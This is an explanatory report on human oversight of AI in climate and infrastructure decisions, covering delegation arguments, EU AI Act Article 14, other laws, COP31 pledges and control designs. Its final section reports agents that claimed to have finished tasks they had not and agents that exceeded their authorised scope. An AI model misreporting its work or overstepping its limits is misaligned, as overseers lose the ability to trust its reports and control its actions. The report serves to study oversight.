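The evidence doesn't show that authoritarian measures are necessary. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that results vary widely among democracies and that fossil fuel interests can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. Mittiga himself cites some evidence that governments with more public deliberation do better. ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, an advocacy article written in reply to him, blames the West's weak climate policy on too little democracy. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (2024) notes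 that authoritarian countries contribute a growing share of emissions and that few researchers have studied their climate politics.

Emergency powers are also supposed to end, but warming will last for generations. Machen and Pearce see a subtler danger in AI. When a president declares an emergency, people know who holds the extra power, but software can spread through ordinary administration without a declaration, a leader or an end date. Talk of an emergency also discourages people from questioning the software.

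### The case for letting a machine decide

Even if an emergency justified concentrating power, it wouldn't follow that a machine should have it. Sætra argues this with a thought experiment in which a society finds a box that takes goals and limits and produces policies, and must decide whether to use it. In rigorous tests, the box clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies.

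His argument for doing so has three premises: people should judge policies by their society's basic values, they should adopt the policies that do best by that standard, and in certain complex areas AI is better than people at finding those policies. He assumes the third premise without claiming it was true when he wrote. People would still debate and set the goals, and they would keep a means of control and a backup.

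A supporter of delegation could make a strong case for letting machines decide climate policy. Ministers have to balance thousands of interacting measures, while a machine could revise the whole plan whenever costs or emissions changed. It would apply the same rule to every district, whether or not an election was near, and the prospect of a later job with an oil company could not influence it. And if people no longer had to follow the details of energy regulation, more of them might join the debate about what kind of society they want.

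Sætra considers five objections: people need politics to flourish, government needs participation to be legitimate, machines can't be moral, nobody can see how the machine reaches its decisions, and nobody is clearly responsible for them. He replies, among other things, that few citizens take part in policymaking now, and that a machine that can't be moral can't be corrupt either. He concludes that the objections fail if the safeguards work.

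A bigger difficulty is that a society could never have the test evidence that makes the box in the story so attractive. An engineer can test cooling software in weeks, but nobody can rerun 50 years of a country's climate policy. Delegation is easier to defend when results come quickly and people agree on the goal.

Goals are also hard to separate from methods. Suppose parliament asks for emissions to halve by 2040 at the lowest cost. The cheapest plan closes every coal mine in one region within three years, while a plan that costs 2% more spreads the closures over ten. Parliament might prefer the slower plan, but it gave no instructions about the region. It can add rules about mines, heating bills and farmland, but with each one it takes back part of the decision it delegated. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, which makes it harder for him to leave them to a machine.

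Lobbyists would also adapt. A coal company can't bribe the software, but it can lobby the people who choose the software's goals, data and supplier. A simple public rule, such as the closure level of the Maeslant Barrier, offers much of the same protection against such influence without machine learning, and outsiders would notice if someone changed it.

Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that societies always combine technocracy and democracy but should be wary of going "all out". According to the University of Oslo, he also warns against careless talk of "democratic" AI, which he wrote an article about with Borgebund and Coeckelbergh.

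### Would the public accept it?

Surveys of attitudes to AI in government give only indirect evidence about climate policy. In *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against a plan to weaken the courts. A combined group of people on the left and in the centre was more favourable to AI in government decisions than people on the right. In both groups, support was associated with believing that this use of AI was legitimate. It was also associated with believing that other Israelis approved, among people on the right, and with seeing AI as useful, among those on the left and in the centre.

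The timing matters because people who feared a right-wing government may have welcomed any check on it. Gur and colleagues also cite research in which people from more corrupt countries were more supportive of AI decisions. High acceptance may therefore reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in machines. The questions were also broad, and someone who welcomes AI in flood forecasting might still object if it set the price of petrol.

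Acceptance can also disappear when people see the results. In August 2020, British students protested against a predictive model used to calculate their grades after exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, and the government backed down. Machen and Pearce use this case to argue that shutting people out leads to resistance later. It also shows that the public can still overturn decisions based on an algorithm, at least when many people are harmed at once and know which minister to blame. A village that loses its flood protection because an algorithm ranked it low has much less power to force a reversal.

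Formal review may not preserve democratic control. Gur and colleagues mention a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to increase employment. Clerks are supposed to review its recommendations but question fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may be very good, but such a low rate suggests that the clerks' role is largely nominal.

### Four principles and how to check them

Machen and Pearce propose four principles for limiting AI's role, though they don't want governments to give up AI. They offer no tests of whether a government follows these principles. The right-hand column lists some possible tests.

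| Principle | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Develop AI for specific fields and treat it as one source of knowledge among many | Whether the record of a decision names other sources and explains what happened when they disagreed |
| Make AI findings part of strong expert and public debate that treats opponents as legitimate | Whether the debate came before the decision, and whether any option changed |
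| Let experts and the public deliberate within the AI process and challenge the values built into it | Whether the agency publishes its goals and weights, and reruns the model when outsiders propose others |
| Value knowledge that is hard to quantify | Whether such knowledge changed a decision or received a written answer |

Rerunning a model with different weights is the easiest of these to verify, since anyone can compare the results. It works best for models like DICE, but an agency that uses a neural network can still publish the network's objective and training data.

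It is hard to tell whether public debate influenced a climate plan. An agency can hold ten public meetings and ignore what people said, and a plan that didn't change after debate may already have been good. It is even harder to check whether an agency respected knowledge that isn't quantified, because counting farmers' letters can't establish whether anyone considered them. An agency could be required to explain in writing why it dropped an option that local people had proposed, so that they could challenge its reasons before the minister chose.

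## What do laws and international bodies require of human oversight?

A duty to explain why options were dropped would open the process around a system to scrutiny. Most existing law on AI is narrower and covers the work of the person who oversees the system. The most detailed rules are in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk and distinguish between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it.

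### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

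Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column shows how the list would apply to an invented system that uses machine learning to cut power to some customers when the grid is about to fail.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that its training data included no failures during snowstorms |
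| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that 200 good recommendations don't prove the next one |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "risk 0.8" is a probability or a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep the district with the hospital connected |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch to a fixed plan for cutting off customers |

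The Act qualifies all five abilities with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which it does not define. Fast systems need some flexibility, because nobody can override a command that takes effect within a second. A provider could argue that limits set in advance are enough in that case, so Article 14 doesn't always require a human in the loop. But a provider whose users have an hour to decide could make the same argument. The article sets no minimum review time or maximum workload.

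Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it only requires that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness alone may only make a reviewer reject more advice, both good and bad. Clause (e) is hard to meet because stopping the system in the example halfway through an emergency could cause the blackout the system was meant to prevent. Its designers therefore have to work out beforehand what a safe state is.

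Paragraph 5 is much stricter. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, and it forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators required this because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not require two people to confirm a decision to cut off a city's electricity.

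Article 26 adds duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties are important because even a provider that supplies a good interface can't decide how many people the deployer has on the night shift.

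### Which climate systems does the Act cover?

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes three that are relevant to climate decisions: safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water; the dispatch of emergency services; and certain systems for migration, asylum and border control. The table shows how the list would apply to the kinds of systems described so far if they were used in the EU.

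| System | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Machine learning that cuts off customers to save the grid | Probably, as a safety component |
| A tool that suggests grid layouts for the next day | Unclear |
| Software that decides which flooded street gets a rescue crew first | Yes |
| Software that helps an official assess an asylum claim | Yes |
| A forecast of how many people will reach a border | No |
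| Flood forecasts, methane detection and economic models such as DICE | Generally no |
| The Maeslant Barrier's closing system | No |

The Act doesn't cover the barrier because people wrote all the rules that its software follows, and the Act's definition of AI excludes such software. Annex III doesn't list flood defences either, so replacing BOS with a neural network would not by itself bring the barrier under that part of the Act. The definition may also exclude GridOptions, which uses conventional optimisation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some machine learning that only speeds up an established physics simulation, with weather models as an example.

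Even for a tool that is clearly AI, the meaning of "safety component" is uncertain. A recital, part of the explanation that precedes the articles, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A tool for planning layouts protects lines from overload, but it also saves money on redispatch. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals are not binding on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

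Under a second exemption, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes the initial judgement. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals.

The migration category in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that assess the risk "posed by a natural person" who wants to enter or has entered the EU, and systems that help to examine individual applications. So it doesn't cover forecasts about groups, such as a prediction that 20,000 people will arrive next month. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding systems that forecast migration movements and border crossings, but the final text left them out.

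There is a case for that choice, because a total doesn't decide anyone's claim and paperwork could discourage agencies from using forecasts to prepare shelter. But a government can also use the total to stop people before they reach the border, and then there is no individual assessment for the Act to regulate. The Act does apply if someone uses a group forecast to score an individual. For example, a visa system that marks down every applicant from a district with a high forecast is high-risk, but the forecast that caused the harm may not be.

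### The delay to December 2027

Providers and deployers don't have to meet most of these requirements yet. The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect three days later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
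|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including electricity, emergency dispatch and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The guide lists 11 changes, and none alters the wording of Article 14 or the list of high-risk uses. One narrows the meaning of "safety component" for products, so that AI serving only purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Grid companies may argue for a similar reading of the electricity category.

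Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the bodies that certify products weren't ready. Providers of electricity and migration systems don't need those bodies, since the Act lets them assess their own compliance. But they do need standards to know what "effectively" means in practice, so the lack of standards is the stronger reason for the delay. The delay gives agencies 16 more months in which they can introduce these systems without meeting the Act's oversight rules.

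Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus also clarified a grace period for existing systems. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a tool in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14.

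The Act's prohibitions, transparency rules and duties for general-purpose models still apply. So does Article 4, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support it. A grid operator could meet the new duty with a course that teaches its engineers very little. Separate EU rules on running power grids already require control-room staff to be trained and certified, whatever software they use.

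The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Having an official sign each decision may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The court considered who effectively controlled the decision, not just who formally made it. The ruling covers scores given to individuals, so it doesn't help a village that an algorithm ranked low for flood protection.

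### Does anyone have to show that oversight works?

The Act requires providers to document which oversight measures a system needs and to monitor its performance after they sell it. It doesn't explicitly require them to test whether overseers notice faulty recommendations. A provider could document a stop button, a clear screen and a training course without finding out how many errors operators catch.

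The law could require a realistic test and a published result without setting a pass mark. A single pass mark would be hard to write into a law that covers both visa offices and power grids, and a company could meet it by testing its staff on easy errors. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 may already give regulators some power to ask for such evidence. If operators in an exercise missed every serious fault, the provider would struggle to argue that people could effectively oversee the system.

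National authorities will enforce these duties. For migration systems, the enforcer will normally be a data protection authority. Fines for providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, which are the main users of migration systems. The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate and fine companies that provide general-purpose models. Those powers could matter if grid operators begin to take emergency advice from large language models, but national authorities will still supervise ordinary control-room tools.

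Outsiders will find some of this hard to check. Providers must register migration systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. Before public bodies use a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will oversee it, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from this assessment.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, whether or not it uses machine learning. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level depends on the system's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

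This is clearer than Article 14, but it settles only who has formal authority. Departments must also publish information on how well a system meets its goals. That is closer to a duty to provide evidence, but it covers the system, not the reviewer. The Treasury Board, which manages the federal government's administration, oversees compliance. The directive doesn't apply to the companies that run Canada's power grids, many of which follow NERC's reliability standards.

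South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to energy companies. It lists energy supply among the fields in which AI can be "high-impact" and requires businesses to arrange human management and supervision of such systems, have a plan for managing risk, and keep records of their safety measures. The statute itself specifies far less than Article 14 of the EU AI Act about what a supervisor must be able to do. Its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is unlikely to deter a large power company. The government also promised at least a year without fines so that businesses could adapt.

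### What countries agreed to at COP31

The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, the most prominent international text of 2026 on AI and climate, requires little human oversight. Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched it in November at COP31, the annual UN climate summit. The pledge describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026).

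WAM's *COP31's Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence's climate footprint* (2026) lists the pledge's four areas: sustainable infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental effects, and support for climate uses of AI in poorer countries. Human control of decisions isn't one of them. Companies and other non-state endorsers must choose at least one commitment, so a company could endorse the pledge by committing to reuse its old servers and still remove human operators from a control room.

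allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) reports that the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments at its launch. Discover Magazine (2026) counted only 11 governments that had signed after the summit: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. Neither the United States nor China had signed, even though voluntary terms like these can attract governments that would reject binding ones.

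The ITU has promised to track progress and hold participants accountable, and endorsers can review progress at each summit until 2030. In a statement quoted by Discover Magazine, Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, said the pledge goes in the right direction but lacks accountability mechanisms. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels warned that the pledge could become a green label for business as usual.

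The Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity, also launched at COP31, are more directly relevant to the systems that warn people of floods and storms. They come from an initiative that the UN, UNESCO and Brazil lead together, and they mainly concern false or unreliable information. According to allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*, one reason for them is that AI-generated images can spread faster than official warnings during a disaster.

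Under the Priorities, governments should also maintain human oversight in climate services, early warnings and public communication, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*, a news summary compiled partly by AI. This guidance covers the weather and flood forecasts that the EU's high-risk list leaves out, but no regulator enforces it. Governments would also have to decide what oversight means for each kind of warning. A forecaster can review a hurricane warning days ahead, but a flash flood warning could be useless by the time she approves it.

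In October 2025, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, called for AI to complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them. It also stressed the importance of a single official voice, the national weather service, according to Meteorological Technology International's *WMO calls for global collaboration on development of AI and machine learning*. Having a single voice at least makes clear who is responsible for a warning, even if it is based on a forecast from a private company's model.

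UNEP takes the most categorical position. In a 2026 publication on methane, quoted by the Jamaica Gleaner, it states that for serious problems at a particular site, "human verification and judgment is needed" before anyone acts on an AI system's output. It argues that AI systems find patterns in historical data but lack the contextual understanding that decisions need. The rule is sensible for methane alerts, which can wait while an analyst checks the site, but it would be a poor one for a grid that has to respond within a second.

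UNEP can't impose this rule on governments or companies, but it applies the rule to its own alerts. Outsiders can see how many flags its analysts reject and how many plumes the analysts find that the models missed. None of the three laws explicitly requires an agency to publish such figures about its reviewers.

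## Which arrangements would keep the decision with people?

An agency can measure how well its reviewers perform and change how they work before any law requires it. To choose among arrangements, it first needs a definition of human control that doesn't depend on someone approving every action.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control, and propose two conditions.

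The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. They describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photos by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It gave good results, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a program for allocating flood aid might match officials' past decisions only because it favours districts with good roads. An agency can test for this by changing a fact that should matter, such as how many people live below the flood line, and checking whether the allocation changes.

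The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She can exercise this control long before the system acts. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency has to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have to make that check possible.

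By this definition, the Maeslant Barrier can be under meaningful human control even though nobody approves its closures. When Rijkswaterstaat lowered the critical level during storm Eleanor, the gates closed at the new level, and engineers can explain how the software works. An official who approves 60 evacuation recommendations an hour based on a risk score she can't interpret does not help meet either condition.

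The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A forecast that helps a border force turn refugees away could meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals.

### Setting limits and offering choices

The most direct way to make software respond to people's reasons is to let them set its objective and forbid certain actions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a learning agent that compares redispatch with a new grid layout. Operators can set how much better the layout has to be before the agent chooses it. Suppose redispatch would bring the most heavily loaded line down to 96% of its limit and a new layout would bring it to 93%. The agent changes the layout if operators require an advantage of 2 percentage points, but uses redispatch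 if they require 5. Because redispatch costs more, this setting also affects what customers pay, so managers and regulators should approve it, not just the operator on duty.

Listing the forbidden actions is harder, because an experienced operator may recognise a bad layout without having a rule for it. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators layouts, asked which they would reject and why, and turned the answers into constraints. This is a good way to get operators' knowledge into the software, and it mainly takes their time. But a constraint that is too broad also excludes useful layouts, and the list covers only the objections that the examples prompted. If no example involved a crew working at a substation, the list may have no rule about crews.

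An operator can use such knowledge if the software offers several options instead of one. The best evidence for this design is the wildfire experiment, in which people choosing from a narrowed set did slightly better than the machine alone, although the experiment was only a game. Comparing options takes longer than approving one, and having a choice gives little protection if all 20 plans rely on the same wrong wind forecast. The list should include a plan made by a different method, and doing nothing. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation. This keeps the machine's answer from influencing their first judgement, and makes it possible to check later how often they changed their minds.

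### Checking proposals and handing over

Checking proposals against an independent physical model can screen out bad ones, as the power-flow check does for grid layouts. The main drawback is the time it takes. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions is too slow for anything but planning a day ahead. Such a check also fails if it relies on the same faulty data as the proposal.

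An agency has to decide in advance what to do when two models disagree. Suppose a learned flood model and a physics-based one each catch 80% of floods, and their errors are unrelated. If the agency acts only when both predict a flood, it catches 64% of floods. If it acts when either one does, it catches 96%, but with more false alarms. Requiring agreement makes sense before a risky action such as switching a substation, while one model's warning may be enough for a cheap precaution such as moving food stocks.

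Software can also hand a decision to a person when its prediction is uncertain. CORDIS reports that the AI4REALNET project has worked on ways to estimate uncertainty, including conformal prediction. In a simple version of conformal prediction, engineers collect the model's past errors and find the margin that 95% of them stayed within. If the margin is 6 percentage points and the model predicts a line load of 92%, the true load is probably between 86% and 98%, so the software may act. If the model predicts 97%, the range reaches 103%, which is above the line's limit, so the software hands the decision to the operator.

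The margin is reliable only if today's conditions resemble those in which the engineers collected the errors. In an unfamiliar storm, the software could make a serious mistake without alerting anyone. When it does alert the operator, the case will probably be difficult, and the operator may be out of practice.

### Expanding authority and keeping skills

An agency can give software more authority in stages as its measured performance improves, as Google did with its data-centre cooling. How long this takes depends on how rare failures have to be. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is

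(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A system that fails once in 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. So engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less often than that. A cooling system that acts every five minutes completes that many in under 11 days, while a flood fund that pays twice a year would need 1,500 years. Even with the cooling system, engineers would learn little about how it handles a heatwave from 11 mild days, and consecutive readings are too similar to count as separate trials.

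In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) propose that software's authority should match the checks on it, since a mismatch creates either danger or needless friction. They developed this hypothesis from 18 interviews about software engineering and have not tested it. It suggests that more autonomy is not always better and that an agency should be ready to reduce it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that models can become less accurate as conditions change. After a major software update or the addition of a large solar park, an agency should therefore move the system back a stage until it has again been shown to work reliably.

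People can take authority back only if they can stop the system and still have the skills to do the work without it. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, regular practice without AI and planted errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. A drawback of practice is that operators may need more redispatch on an evening without the tool.

Errors should be planted in exercises, not in live operations, and a single exercise gives only a rough estimate of how often operators catch them. If operators catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that staff may resist if managers use the results to judge individuals. A drill can also be falsely reassuring if the manual procedure still depends on the system's own forecasts.

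### Records and outside scrutiny

*From Principles to Practice* (2024) explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. But a log of the software's actions doesn't show whether a person was in control. To judge why an official blocked a flood payment, a reviewer needs the forecast, the options the official saw, those the software had discarded, and the official's reasons. It also helps to record how long each decision took. Mitchell and colleagues consider it a possible sign of fading attention when officials spend less and less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same. It could also mean that officials have become more skilled, so the agency should re-examine a sample of their decisions.

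Auditors can find mistakes that everyone inside an agency has missed, as the formal check of the Maeslant Barrier's software showed. Audits cost money. Some grid data could help an attacker, so an auditor may have to work in confidence and publish only the conclusions. An audit is less credible if the software's supplier chooses the auditor and the test cases.

People affected by a decision may know things that no auditor would think to check. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that to challenge a system, these people need a recognised right to object and the resources to do so, as well as readable records. They also need to be able to object in time. A village, for example, would have to challenge a flood trigger before the flood.

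### Three decisions with different deadlines

The best place for people in the decision process depends on how much time they have, how often they can learn from results, and what happens if nobody responds.

| | Switching a grid | Releasing flood aid | Setting an emissions path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes | Days | Years |
| What people approve | A list of remedies, in advance | A trigger and a list of recipients, in advance | The path itself |
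| What happens if nobody responds | The best approved remedy goes ahead | The payments go ahead | Existing law stays in force |

De Schutter (2026) writes in *Towards real-time, optimization-based transmission grid congestion management* that congestion on Germany's grid can change too quickly for operators to manage it efficiently through advance planning alone. Suppose a line fails at 14:03 and leaves a neighbouring line at 112% of its limit, a load it can withstand for ten minutes. The software tests 40 remedies that operators approved the week before and shows the operator the three that pass the power-flow check. If she hasn't chosen one by 14:08, the software carries out the best of the three. If none of the 40 passes, it alerts her and starts a fixed redispatch plan rather than devising a new remedy.

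Operators are in the loop when they approve the list and on the loop during the failure. This makes good use of their judgement, because five minutes is long enough to notice that a crew is working at the substation but too short to design a new layout. The company could start with one substation and add others as results come in. It also needs a stop button that leaves the grid in a safe state, and shifts in which operators work without the tool. Customers can't object during the failure, but a regulator can examine the list and the records beforehand or afterwards.

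For flood aid, officials use the cost–loss rule to choose in advance the forecast level that triggers payment, and they let people check the list of recipients before the flood season. When the forecast reaches that level, a duty officer has six hours to compare it with river gauges and a second model. The money then goes out unless the officer has blocked it for one of a few agreed reasons.

If payments required her approval instead, nobody would be paid when she was ill or out of reach. An unnecessary payment costs the fund money, but a missed one may leave families without food. Floods are too rare for the agency to give the software authority in stages, so it should test the trigger on past floods and keep reviewing the results. The agency can stop a payment only before sending it. It should also practise paying people from a printed list in case the phone network fails.

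A government setting an emissions path has time to examine every assumption, and no track record could justify letting software choose the path. People should therefore be involved throughout and use the model only to inform their decision. Ministers can compare several paths, and outsiders can rerun the model with their own assumptions. A physical model can be used to check the predicted warming but not the value judgements.

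*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions for meaningful human control to scientific models. In its version, tracing requires someone who can understand the model's behaviour by the standards of her field. If an emulator predicts 2.1 °C of warming, a climate scientist should be able to explain the result and say when the emulator stops matching the full simulation. A parliament can also ask the modellers to rerun the calculation with more weight on poor households. If the recommended path doesn't change, it may be a robust choice, or the model may not be using the new weight. The modellers should be able to say which. Parliament can revise the path every few years, but some steps, such as closing a coal mine, are hard to reverse, so it should hold a separate review before each of them.

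### When approval takes too long

Strict approval requirements can lead to deaths or add emissions. A family waiting for an official's signature may run out of food or be unable to leave before a flood. If an operator takes half an hour to approve a plan that would let a wind farm produce 60 megawatts more, gas plants may have to generate the missing 30 megawatt-hours, which releases about 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

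In the earlier example about moving food stocks before floods, the reviewer saved the district $7.1 million over 400 recommendations, an average of $17,750 each. If waiting for her approval costs more than that per recommendation, the district would be better off without the approval step.

Rules agreed in advance avoid most of this delay because people do their thinking before the emergency starts. The grid remedies and the flood trigger both work this way. The decision stays with people as long as someone with the authority approves the rule and the rule expires unless they renew it. A rule can still fit a situation badly, so the duty officer keeps a limited veto. Case-by-case approval is still better where waiting does little harm and mistakes are hard to undo, as when UNEP tells a government that a particular company is leaking methane.

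### Agents that plan and act over many steps

Rules are harder to agree on in advance for the newer systems known as AI agents. The grid agents described earlier choose among switching actions, while the newer ones, often built on large language models, break a goal into steps, use other software and keep acting until they finish. A relief agency might tell one to pay 20,000 households and leave it to contact banks, correct records and schedule deliveries.

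The agency loses most of the benefit if a person has to approve every step, but a person who reviews only the totals may notice harm too late. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a professor's calendar. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students who need supervision. The relief agent could likewise postpone help to one remote village because of a blocked road and to another because of a missing bank record, and after a week every remote village could still be waiting.

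Baum and colleagues want people to specify four things before an agent starts.

| What people specify | For the relief agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay every listed household within 72 hours |
| Limits on its authority | Pay only people on the list, and never change the list |
| Considerations to weigh | Remote households should not wait longer than others |
| When to hand back control | One district falls 20 percentage points behind the average, or 5% of payments fail |

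After each run, people inspect what happened and revise the instructions. The case for this arrangement is philosophical, and the method is untested. Its main weakness is that a gap in the instructions may harm people before anyone finds it. Baum and colleagues suggest simulating runs beforehand, which should catch some of these gaps.

Small risks also add up over many steps. If an agent has a 99.5% chance of staying within its limits at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of staying within them for all 200 steps of a task. If it exceeds them, its own report may not show this. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. The agency should therefore check payments against the bank's records instead of relying on the agent's summary.

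In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Written instructions are therefore not enough to protect a power grid, a dam or a payment system, and the limits have to be built into equipment and software that the agent can't change. CISA says language models are typically used in a company's business systems, potentially on data exported from the control network, while predictive models typically work closer to the machinery. Infrastructure companies should keep that separation for now. An agent can have a copy of the data, but no connection for sending commands. Any switching action it suggests should go through the same physical check as any other, and a person should enter the command.

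Baum and colleagues argue that an organisation that can't meet the requirements for overseeing a high-risk agent should postpone using it rather than relax the requirements. For power grids, that delay seems acceptable. At the two grid companies studied in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), operators still find layouts from experience, so they can keep the grid running while engineers test the agents in a simulator.
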